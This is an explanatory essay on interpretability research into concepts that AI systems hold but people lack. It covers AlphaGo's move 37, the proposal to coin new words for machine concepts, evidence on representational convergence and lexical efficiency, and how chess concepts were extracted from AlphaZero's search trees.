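# New words for machine concepts, and teaching people what machines have discovered

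## Human concepts, machine concepts and missing words

A machine concept is a pattern that a trained AI system uses and that may not match any idea people already have. Some researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how these systems work internally, want people to find these patterns, learn the useful ones and coin words for them. They base their proposal on experiments with game-playing programs and language models. It also raises the older question of whether anyone can fill a gap in the vocabulary on purpose.

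The stock example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world. Its move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone set diagonally beside an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are ordinary moves, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, an "unconventional" choice according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). Players thought this was one line too far from the edge because it lets the opponent take a broad strip of territory underneath.

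Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that it "goes against all conventional teaching". DeepMind's engineers later examined the program and put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), by the Cornell computer scientist Sarah Dean, reports that Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

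Go players could describe the move as a "fifth-line shoulder hit", but they lacked a general idea that made it a good move and that they could have applied on another board. Long commentaries soon followed. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reported that Fan Hui and two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, had analysed the whole match. But if a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps its holder sort cases or solve tasks, an account of one move is not yet a concept. The interpretability researcher Been Kim makes this point in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, saying that people may understand the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, and still not know how to generalise it.

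Move 37 is somewhat more famous than it deserves. Hassabis calls it decisive, and says that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo was, disagrees in the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37*. He says that modern programs' estimates of each side's chances change little around that point, that Lee's reply was fine, and that other moves were about as good. KataGo's analysis is the better evidence because it is the stronger program. It also confirms that the move was sound. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo plays the same shoulder hit after one exchange of stones. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before searching ahead, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a human player, so the programs and human players clearly differ on the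 move, even if it did not decide the game.

### Two overlapping circles

Kim, who works at Google DeepMind, used move 37 in a 2022 keynote at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to introduce a picture that later work has kept. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes it as two partly overlapping regions, one for what humans have a representation of and one for what machines have a representation of. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows, where "know" covers concepts, knowledge and the abilities that come with them. Saying that a program knows something is shorthand for saying that its internal numbers carry information that improves its results.

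The overlap, M∩H, is larger than one might guess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet Kim and her collaborators found ordinary chess concepts in its network, such as whether a player is in check. H−M contains what only humans know. Kim's example, in a Stanford lecture that circulates as *Model Interpretability & Editing* (2023), is the sentence "this dog is fluffy". The example no longer fits language models, which handle such sentences easily, but it still fits AlphaGo, which takes only Go positions as input. M therefore has to be defined for a particular system, and H for a particular population. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because centuries of recorded play and a numerical rating system make it fairly clear what the best humans know. M−H, the region that matters most to this research, holds what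 the machine knows and humans do not, and Kim places move 37 there.

Even concepts that humans and machines appear to share can differ. Researchers at the University of Tübingen found that image-recognition networks rely more on texture, such as an elephant's skin, than on outline. A network and a child may therefore both label a picture "elephant" while using different cues. The article *Been Kim* uses this result to argue for studying these systems as a scientist would study an unfamiliar species. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect most apparently shared concepts to differ in this way on close inspection. Research on how far two systems' internal representations agree is called representational alignment, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists half a dozen other names for the same idea.

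Kim wanted to enlarge the overlap and thought this would require a language. *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of her ICLR keynote, describes a language that would let people learn from AI and be inspired by it. She did not expect it to look like any human language, and thought different tasks would probably need different languages.

### Three situations that look alike

Talk of "missing words" runs together three situations with different remedies.

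A lexical gap occurs when a community has a concept, or could grasp it at once, but has no single word for it. The Dutch word *gezelligheid* means a sense of warmth and cosiness, sometimes of friendship, in company. English has no single equivalent, but an English speaker who reads that gloss has most of the idea and can probably remember an evening that fits. Borrowing the word saves time. In other cases, people who lack the word also lack part of the concept. Kim, who is Korean, describes *jeong* as more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. She thinks a foreigner would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it truly.

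People can also lack a concept that they are able to learn. One example is AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion, in which a player, near the start of the game, enters a corner that the opponent has already staked out. Textbooks had long advised against it, because the standard continuation gives the invader the corner but gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, so it took the territory and gave up only moderate influence. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explained this in a few lines and three diagrams, using terms that Go players already had, and at least one professional had by then tried the idea in an official game. But Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's tactics although nobody fully understood how they led to victory, and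 that the copying had not yet brought consistent wins.

The remaining possibility is a pattern that people cannot learn at all. Hewitt and colleagues point to adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input, such as one irrelevant word in a prompt, looks meaningless to a person but sharply alters what the system does. They doubt that humans will ever be able to reason about such cases. They may be right, but this is hard to establish, because when people fail to learn something, the teaching may be at fault. Kim mentions that the AlphaZero study included chess concepts that none of the grandmasters learned, but this could be because the concepts were out of reach or because the lessons were too short.

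Move 37 does not fit neatly into any of the three. KataGo's developer thinks that judging its merit comes down to a feel for which positions will turn out well over the next fifty to a hundred moves, and that nobody could usefully put this feel into words. The developer also suggests that today's professionals may have a different intuition about such moves, because they have practised with strong programs for years. If so, a person can learn a machine concept without being able to state it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to close the gap with new words.

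How much a new word helps depends on whether people already have the concept or can learn it. For a concept they already have, such as *gezelligheid*, a word is nearly all they need. For a concept they have yet to learn, a word lets them refer to it while they study it, but they still need teaching to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues also distinguish between referring to a concept and understanding it. For a pattern beyond human learning, a word may only let people refer to it.

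### Where a concept sits in a machine

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. The input, such as a photograph or a chess position, is encoded as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the layers produce for one input.

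AlphaGo's workings are not secret. Dean observes that it consists of fairly standard pieces, and she agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "a very, very simple program". But an engineer can print out every activation behind a move and still not understand why the move was good.

Researchers learn more by treating a layer's activations as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Several hundred fix a point in a space nobody can picture, but the geometry works the same way. In Kim's earlier method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), people first collect pictures of, say, striped things. Researchers run these and other pictures through an image network and record the activations. If the striped pictures lie further in some direction than the rest, that direction is a concept vector for "striped". Researchers can then check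 whether moving the activations in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

The arithmetic is a weighted sum. If *v* is the concept vector and *z* the activations for one input, the score is

*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ

and a higher score means more of the concept. Take an invented layer with three activations and the vector (2, 0, −1). A striped shirt with activations (3, 1, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. A plain shirt with activations (1, 4, 2) scores 2 + 0 − 2 = 0.

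One reason to expect a concept to be a direction, rather than a more complicated shape, is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so the rest of the network can easily use whatever shows up in a weighted sum. Schut and colleagues call the assumption that concepts are directions strong, but they adopt it because researchers have recovered a wide range of concepts this way in many kinds of network. They accept that they may miss concepts that take another form. They therefore define a concept more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task, contains no irrelevant information, and can be represented by a vector in AlphaZero's activations.

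People can choose pictures for "striped" because they already know the concept and have a word for it. They can't do this for a concept in M−H, because they don't know what to look for. The researcher has to work from the system's behaviour instead, and ends up with a list of numbers that has no name.

How people might name a machine's concept depends on the system. A game-playing system such as AlphaZero takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win, which a search procedure uses to look ahead. It learned from the rules and from games against itself, and it contains no words. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It learned from a very large amount of human writing, so it shares people's vocabulary, though it may not use every word as they do.

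A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word piece in its vocabulary, and feeds that list into its first layer when the word appears in a text. The embedding is the same every time the word occurs, while the activations in later layers depend on the whole passage. Because the embeddings form a table, an engineer can add a row for a neologism, a newly coined word, and train only that row. Hewitt and colleagues used this method to give a model new words without changing the rest of it.

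### What a learner can reach

The chess study and the work on new words share an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, the zone of proximal development. This zone covers what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. Schut and colleagues worked with four top grandmasters because they hoped that some of M−H would lie inside the zone of the strongest human players. Hewitt and colleagues say a successful neologism needs what they call proximity, meaning that it should refer to something just outside people's present understanding but still within reach.

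This means that whether a concept can be learned depends on the learner and on the help available. A club player may not understand a plan that a world champion learns from a few positions. Vygotsky's more capable peer can notice where a pupil goes wrong and try another explanation, whereas AlphaZero supplies only moves and evaluations. Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' skill at finding patterns in examples, so they taught their concepts without coining terms. They acknowledge that other fields may need new language.

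To bring a concept out of M−H and into general use, researchers have to find it inside the system and show that it affects what the system does. They have to teach it to people who already know enough to learn it. The concept also needs a name that those people, and preferably machines, can use, and the name has to catch on with people who had no part in coining it. The order can vary, and some concepts skip a step. Go professionals, for example, adopted the early 3-3 invasion before they understood it, and they used a name that Go already had.

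## The argument that understanding AI requires new words

Researchers can find a concept inside a machine and teach it to people without naming it, as they did in the chess study. The case for naming comes mostly from the position paper by Hewitt and colleagues, which proposes neologisms. The paper includes small experiments in which a language model learns new words for the length, variety and quality of its answers, but Hewitt and colleagues say their position does not depend on any one method.

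They assume that human and machine concepts differ, illustrating this with Go and chess but not otherwise defending it. The mismatch extends to everyday ideas. For instance, a model's training may have led it to associate the phrase "high-quality code" with programs that an engineer would reject.

They treat understanding and control as one communication problem. To control a model, people have to communicate a human concept to it, and to understand it, they have to learn a machine concept. A new word could help with either. They count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it, and they admit that this practical standard leaves open whether an explanation truly reflects what happens inside the model. It also means that people could control a model without understanding it. A driver can press a button marked "sport" and get the expected result without knowing what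 it changes in the engine, and a user could do the same with a word that reliably improves a model's answers.

One reason to use words, rather than diagrams or dials, is that successful words settle at a useful level of detail. We have no word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, because we would almost never need it. A word like "thing" applies everywhere but tells the listener very little. The chess term "fork", for one piece attacking two others at once, is specific enough to act on and applies in thousands of games. The statement "AlphaZero will sacrifice material for a positional advantage" is true, but too broad to predict a move.

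Words also combine. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" and "courthouse", and someone with a word for a model's own notion of a good answer could ask for answers that are good in that sense but short. Giving people a dial for each concept would not by itself let them modify and combine those concepts with words like "but", "not" and "extremely".

The last reason is that familiar words may mislead the researchers themselves. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in one of its networks that tracked fairly well whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues worry that this word, though not a bad label, invites people to assume that the neuron follows everything they mean by sentiment. They would write it as "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human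 one in regular ways that nobody has yet worked out.

This is the weakest of the three reasons. It comes with no experiment showing that researchers who use a marked word make fewer mistakes, and the small M would be easy to drop in conversation. A new name can also mislead by making a loose group of behaviours look like one thing. Still, the bias is real, and a reminder takes little effort.

### Whether scale will close the gap

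Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. One is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself, because larger models trained on more data keep getting closer to human abilities. They reply that adversarial inputs will probably continue to baffle people, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since by definition they do things people don't yet know how to do.

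Superhuman results alone do not show that M−H contains anything. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but has no concept of multiplication that people lack. A program can win by applying familiar ideas faster or to more cases, so researchers have to examine its concepts to find out whether it has any that people don't.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known argument for convergence a year earlier, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. They gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network must handle, the fewer internal arrangements will work. Larger networks are more likely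 to reach the best arrangement, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which leaves less room for them to differ.

For their main test, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both models. A score of 1 means that the lists of neighbours match completely. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against the vision models, but the best score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained. Chance would give about 0.01 for lists of ten neighbours drawn from 1,024 items, so the agreement is real but far from complete.

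Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that bigger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Layers with more numbers resemble each other more by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measuring how much similarity remained. The correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They interpret this to mean that models become more similar in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

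That may be too pessimistic about overall similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced the lost trend at least partly to the correction for picking the best pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with language model size, so they consider global convergence an open question. Two other results from 2026 weigh against convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on the same kind of overall measure), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design rather than learning. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that concept structure matched strongly across Qwen models of different sizes but weakly across model families.

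All of this compares machines with one another, but the objection was about machines and people. Even if the Platonic hypothesis were entirely right, models would converge on reality, not on the human view of it. Where people are wrong about reality, or have never looked, better models would agree with one another and move away from us. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and say that special-purpose systems might find shortcuts that never converge. AlphaZero is a special-purpose system, since it only plays board games.

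Direct comparisons between models and people give mixed results. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with 21 language models, asking them to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into kinds, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared the mix for each noun with the human mix. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, but no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

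But the result depends on how one asks. When Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate nouns on named scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or touch, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and here larger models did better. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) similarly reports that larger models' ratings were closer to people's on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy (the quality of being alive). *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 75 models on judging how similar concepts are, and no standard benchmark of model ability fully accounted for how closely their judgements matched people's.

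So the reply's conclusion is right, though stronger grounds for it were available by the end of 2026. Scale closes some parts of the gap but not others. The partial convergence among models also helps anyone coining words, because if different models place the same things close together, a name for one model's grouping has some chance of fitting another's, at least within a model family.

### Whether existing words are enough

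The most serious objection is that people already have all the words they need. They extend their knowledge all the time by combining old words into longer descriptions, and they lack only a good method for turning machine concepts into such descriptions.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, though perhaps at great length. But they argue that lacking a short word stifles communication. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to say what a house is every time we mentioned one, and talking about houseboats would be even harder.

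After this concession, the argument is only that new words are more concise. That fits poorly with the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, and with its opening line from Wittgenstein, that the limits of one's language are the limits of one's world. If a long description is always possible, people can still say what they want about a machine in existing words, but they will bother to do so less often.

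How much that matters depends partly on how often the concept is used. Suppose a concept takes 12 words to describe, and teaching someone a one-word name for it takes 60 words. Using the description *n* times takes 12*n* words, while teaching the name and using it *n* times takes 60 + *n*. At five uses, the description still takes fewer words, 60 against 65. At six uses, the description takes 72 words and the name takes 66, and the name continues to take fewer words after that. In general, a name that takes *T* words to teach saves words over a description of *d* words once *n* is larger than *T*/(*d* − 1).

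The result depends on the number of listeners and the length of the description. Each new listener has to be taught the name, so a speaker who uses it only twice with each of a hundred people needs far more words to teach it than it saves. Descriptions also get shorter with use. In experiments where pairs of people repeatedly refer to the same odd shapes, "upside down martini glass in a wire stand" soon becomes "martini". If the description in the example shrank to three words, the name would not save words overall until the thirty-first use. This may be why Go players have managed well enough with "fifth-line shoulder hit".

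However, people may need much of the lesson anyway. If they have to study examples to grasp a machine concept at all, they have to do so whether or not it has a name. The name adds perhaps a sentence to the lesson, and it starts to save words almost at once. Concision is therefore a better argument for naming concepts that are hard to learn than for naming ones that a phrase already conveys, provided that people need to mention them again.

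Hewitt and colleagues could also have argued that a word can be more accurate than a description. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, looked for categories that have a common word in Chinese or in English but not in both. English has "beverages", while Chinese has separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. Chinese has *tiáowèipǐn*, roughly anything used to season food, including salt, vinegar and soy sauce, which has no exact English match. One participant saw a grid of nine words with three highlighted and wrote a clue. Another participant, who spoke the same language, had to use the clue to pick out the three words.

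People chose more accurately when their language had a word for the category, and the advantage came entirely from clues that used the word. Having the word made no measurable difference to how similar people judged the items to be, so English speakers' advantage did not come from seeing wine and juice as more alike. The word conveyed the category better than the phrases people made up in its place, even though both groups knew all the foods and objects involved.

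This is good evidence that a paraphrase does not work as well as a word. It is weaker evidence for coining words, since "beverages" works only because both people learned it years ago. A new word may communicate worse than a clumsy phrase until people have built up a similar shared history with it.

### Feature maps and exact accounts

Some interpretability researchers would rather map a model completely than develop new words for it. If they could chart every feature, every circuit that connects features, and the function of each, they could explain any of the model's decisions in full. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this approach does not scale to very large models and would not be enough even if it did. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not understand the worm in any meaningful sense.

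The worm comparison is suggestive but unfair to the map-makers. A worm's wiring diagram leaves out much of what the neurons are doing, whereas an engineer can record every weight and activation in a network, stop it at any point, change a number and run it again. Whether the maps will scale is an engineering question that arguments about words can't settle. A stronger objection to the maps is that someone has to label each feature, and anyone who writes "emotion" or "deception" beside one has the same problem as with the sentiment neuron. The two programmes are therefore less opposed than the paper makes them look, since a good map would show people which concepts there are to name.

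A related view holds that abstraction is itself the problem, and that the ideal is an exact account of the mechanism that leaves out as little as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply by asking where exactness should stop. It could stop at layers, individual units, the code, the silicon or the atoms in the silicon, and nobody thinks an atom-by-atom account would explain a chatbot. They add that an exact account conveys information only from machine to human, and that its parts may be hard for people to learn, because nobody chose them with people in mind.

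The atoms example is a bit of a straw man, since people who reverse-engineer networks also work with abstractions and mostly disagree about which ones. But the argument is right that any account a person can hold in mind leaves things out, so the choice is about what to leave out. The objection still has some force where rare cases matter most. A word that fits a model's behaviour 99 times in 100 is a good word, but anyone who relies on it will miss the hundredth case, which may be the only one that matters for checking whether the system is safe.

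### How much detail a word should carry

Hewitt and colleagues claim that successful words settle at a useful level of abstraction. This sounds sensible, but they give only a few examples. Linguists and cognitive scientists have tested a similar claim on whole vocabularies.

Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, studied words for relatives. A language with one word for all relatives would be very easy to learn but nearly useless, while one with a separate word for each would be precise but hard to learn. Kemp and Regier measured simplicity by counting the rules needed to define a language's terms from basic notions such as "parent" and "female". English needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States in which men and women use different words for their grandchildren, needs 24. They measured precision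 by how much more information a listener needs to identify the relative after hearing the word. "My grandmother" could mean either of two people, and if both are equally likely, the listener needs one bit of information, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

They then compared the systems of 487 languages with a very large number of possible systems that no known language uses. Most real systems lay close to the frontier, where a system cannot become more precise without becoming more complex.

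Colour gives a more general version of the same idea. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, used the names that speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, and of American English, gave to 330 coloured chips. They proposed that a good set of colour words makes the following quantity as small as possible:

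I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

*M* stands for the meanings a speaker may have in mind, *W* for the words, and *U* for the things in the world, here the colours themselves. This *M* is unrelated to the M that stands for what a machine knows. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one item gives about another. I(M;W) is how much a listener can learn from a word about what the speaker had in mind. It counts against a vocabulary, because a vocabulary that draws many distinctions is complex. I(W;U) is how much the listener can learn from the word about the actual colour, and this accuracy counts in the vocabulary's favour. β (beta) sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

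For example, suppose two similar shades come up equally often, and a speaker with one shade in mind is only 80 percent sure it isn't the other. With a separate word for each shade, the complexity is 1 bit, but because of the speaker's uncertainty, the words carry only about 0.28 bits about the actual shade. The total is therefore 1 − 0.28β. With one word for both shades, the total is 0. Since a smaller total is better, separate words beat a single word only when β is above about 3.6.

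Zaslavsky and colleagues found that every language in their data came close to the best possible trade-off, and that small changes in β accounted for much of the difference between languages.

This partly supports the position paper, since languages do seem to add detail only where it is worth the extra complexity. But in the theory, the right level of detail depends on how much a community values precision. The best solutions range from one word for everything, when β is 1 or less, to a separate word for every meaning, when β is very large. A grandmaster preparing for a title match might want three words for a pattern in AlphaZero's play that a club player doesn't need to name at all.

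Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025) point out in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* that a very vague vocabulary can count as optimally efficient because it is so simple, yet be too ambiguous to be useful. They also criticise earlier work for assuming that speakers of all languages need to mention the same things equally often and that listeners interpret every word perfectly. Both assumptions fail badly for a newly coined word, because hardly anyone has needed to mention the concept before and most listeners will misunderstand the word at first.

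The studies also describe vocabularies that many people have already shaped through use. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes the efficiency of colour words to generations of learners who pass them on and use them with each other. A researcher who coins a word for a machine concept must guess how specific to make it, and learns only later whether people keep the word, narrow its meaning or stop using it.

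Machines can come under similar pressure, but only in some conditions. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. The networks' colour words balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, but this depended on the networks using separate symbols, as people do with words. A person types a neologism into a language model as a single symbol, but training can adjust its embedding very finely. Nothing in that training forces the embedding to stay as simple as a human word, so a neologism could work well on the model and still contain more detail, or stranger detail, than any person could learn from using it.

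## How new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

Researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's network contained concepts that chess players already had, which was easier than finding new ones.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) represents each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For the "bishop pair", the function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a score, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a strong chess program with hand-coded rules for judging positions, and McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own.

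For each concept, they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of one layer's activations. They adjusted the weights to predict the concept's value as accurately as possible on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games, then tested the probe on 30,000 others. The network itself did not change. If a probe predicts well, the layer must carry information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

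They did this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in training. Most probes performed poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. The probes also did badly on the raw board input and on an untrained network, so they were measuring something that training had added. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the weights for knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled near their textbook values.

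This approach can find only the concepts on its list, and the results suggested that the later layers of the network represented others. Accuracy usually levelled off around the tenth of 20 layers, then fell for some concepts. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into components without a list, they could not explain most of the components in the later layers. They called for new methods of discovering concepts, and Schut and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, developed one.

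### The lines AlphaZero rejected

AlphaZero's network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of every move that led there. Later passes favour moves with good averages and moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After thousands of passes, the search has usually visited the strongest moves most often.

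The finished search tree contains the line AlphaZero chose and many it rejected, with a value and visit count for each. Schut and colleagues used this record in place of human labels. They assumed that if AlphaZero clearly preferred one line to another, some concept explained the preference, and that they could find it by comparing the network's activations along the two lines.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, reports that the lines were five or ten single moves deep. A rejected line counted only if AlphaZero valued it at least 0.20 lower than the chosen line, visited it noticeably less often, or both. When two lines were closer than that, AlphaZero might have picked one arbitrarily, so comparing them would be uninformative.

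Because the method follows a sequence of positions, it looks for what Schut and colleagues call dynamic concepts. In their driving analogy, a car being on the highway is a static concept, which one snapshot can show, while a car accelerating is a dynamic concept.

### Finding the smallest vector

For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

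*v* is the concept vector, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are one layer's activations *t* moves into the chosen line and a rejected line, respectively. *T* is the length of the line. The chosen line must score at least as high on the concept as the rejected line at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping this sum small tends to push most entries to exactly zero, so the vector relies on few activations. This suits the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

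Taken literally, the published formula has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which gives every position a score of 0, satisfies every condition, and has the smallest possible norm. A working version needs a requirement that the formula omits, such as a margin by which the chosen line must outscore the alternatives. The example below uses a margin of 1.

In an invented example, a layer has two activations, which are (3, 2) one move into the chosen line and (1, 1) in a rejected line, A. The condition is then 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. The vector with the smallest L1 norm that meets it is (0.5, 0), with a norm of 0.5. It uses only the first activation, where the two lines differ most. Minimising the ordinary (Euclidean) length instead would give (0.4, 0.2), which uses both.

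Suppose AlphaZero also rejected a line B with activations (3, 1). B's first activation is the same as the chosen line's, so that activation can't explain the choice. B adds the condition v₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0, 1), which uses the second activation instead of the first.

Schut and colleagues used several rejected lines for this reason. Some branch off at the starting position and others at later points along the chosen line, so the vector has to fit several of AlphaZero's decisions. They hoped this would reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector stood for several unrelated things.

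Schut and colleagues call a plan active if it increases a concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces, and prophylactic if it avoids increasing one, such as the loss of a piece. For a prophylactic plan they reverse the inequality, so that the rejected line must have the higher score. Reversing every inequality flips the signs of the vector, so (0, 1) in the example becomes (0, −1). Because the calculation can't distinguish a plan that increases a concept from one that avoids increasing its opposite, a person has to judge which it is from the positions.

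The network's input shows each position from the side of the player to move, so the point of view alternates along a line of play. For concepts that concern only one player, Schut and colleagues used every second position.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people already had. For the presence of a particular piece, vectors from layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, met the conditions on 99 percent of examples not used to find them. The figure was 92 percent for strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. A random vector would meet the conditions on about half of examples.

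The researchers also tested whether the vectors affected AlphaZero's play. When they nudged the network's activations in the direction of a concept vector, it solved more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was larger for vectors that had done better on the unseen examples. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, since a layer may contain information that doesn't affect the output. But the experiment used familiar themes from the puzzle set, so it supports the general method and not any particular new concept.

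### Deciding which vectors to keep

Finding a vector proves very little, because one can be found for almost any pair of lines, whether or not AlphaZero was following a plan. A chosen line ten moves deep, with rejected lines branching off at several points, gives at most a few dozen inequalities. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so the vector has far more adjustable numbers than conditions to meet. Schut and colleagues also knew that many of their candidates would be familiar concepts or would apply to only one position, so the method relies mainly on filtering the candidates.

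To choose positions to study, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and compared the finished network with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength in chess, and by its usual formula a player with a 75-point advantage should score about 61 percent. (The preprint gives 68 percent.) The researchers kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves. AlphaZero must have learned to prefer its final move in these positions late in training, when it was already very strong, so the positions are less likely to involve simple concepts. This doesn't show that the concepts they do involve are new to people.

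The researchers chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and, for each layer, stacked the activations into a table with one row per position. They computed the table's rank, the number of independent directions among its rows. For example, the rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie along one direction, so a table of them has rank 1, and adding the row (1, 0) raises the rank to 2.

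| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value part) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value part) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy part) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games vary in 412 more directions than human games, about 5 percent more. Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts and take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. The ranks are nearly equal at the input, so the difference is less likely to come simply from AlphaZero reaching a wider range of board positions. They looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the gaps were largest.

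Still, an extra direction may not be a concept that a player could use. AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may represent positions from those games in more detail than positions from human games, regardless of what human players knew. The rank comparison is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it is weak evidence that M−H contains anything.
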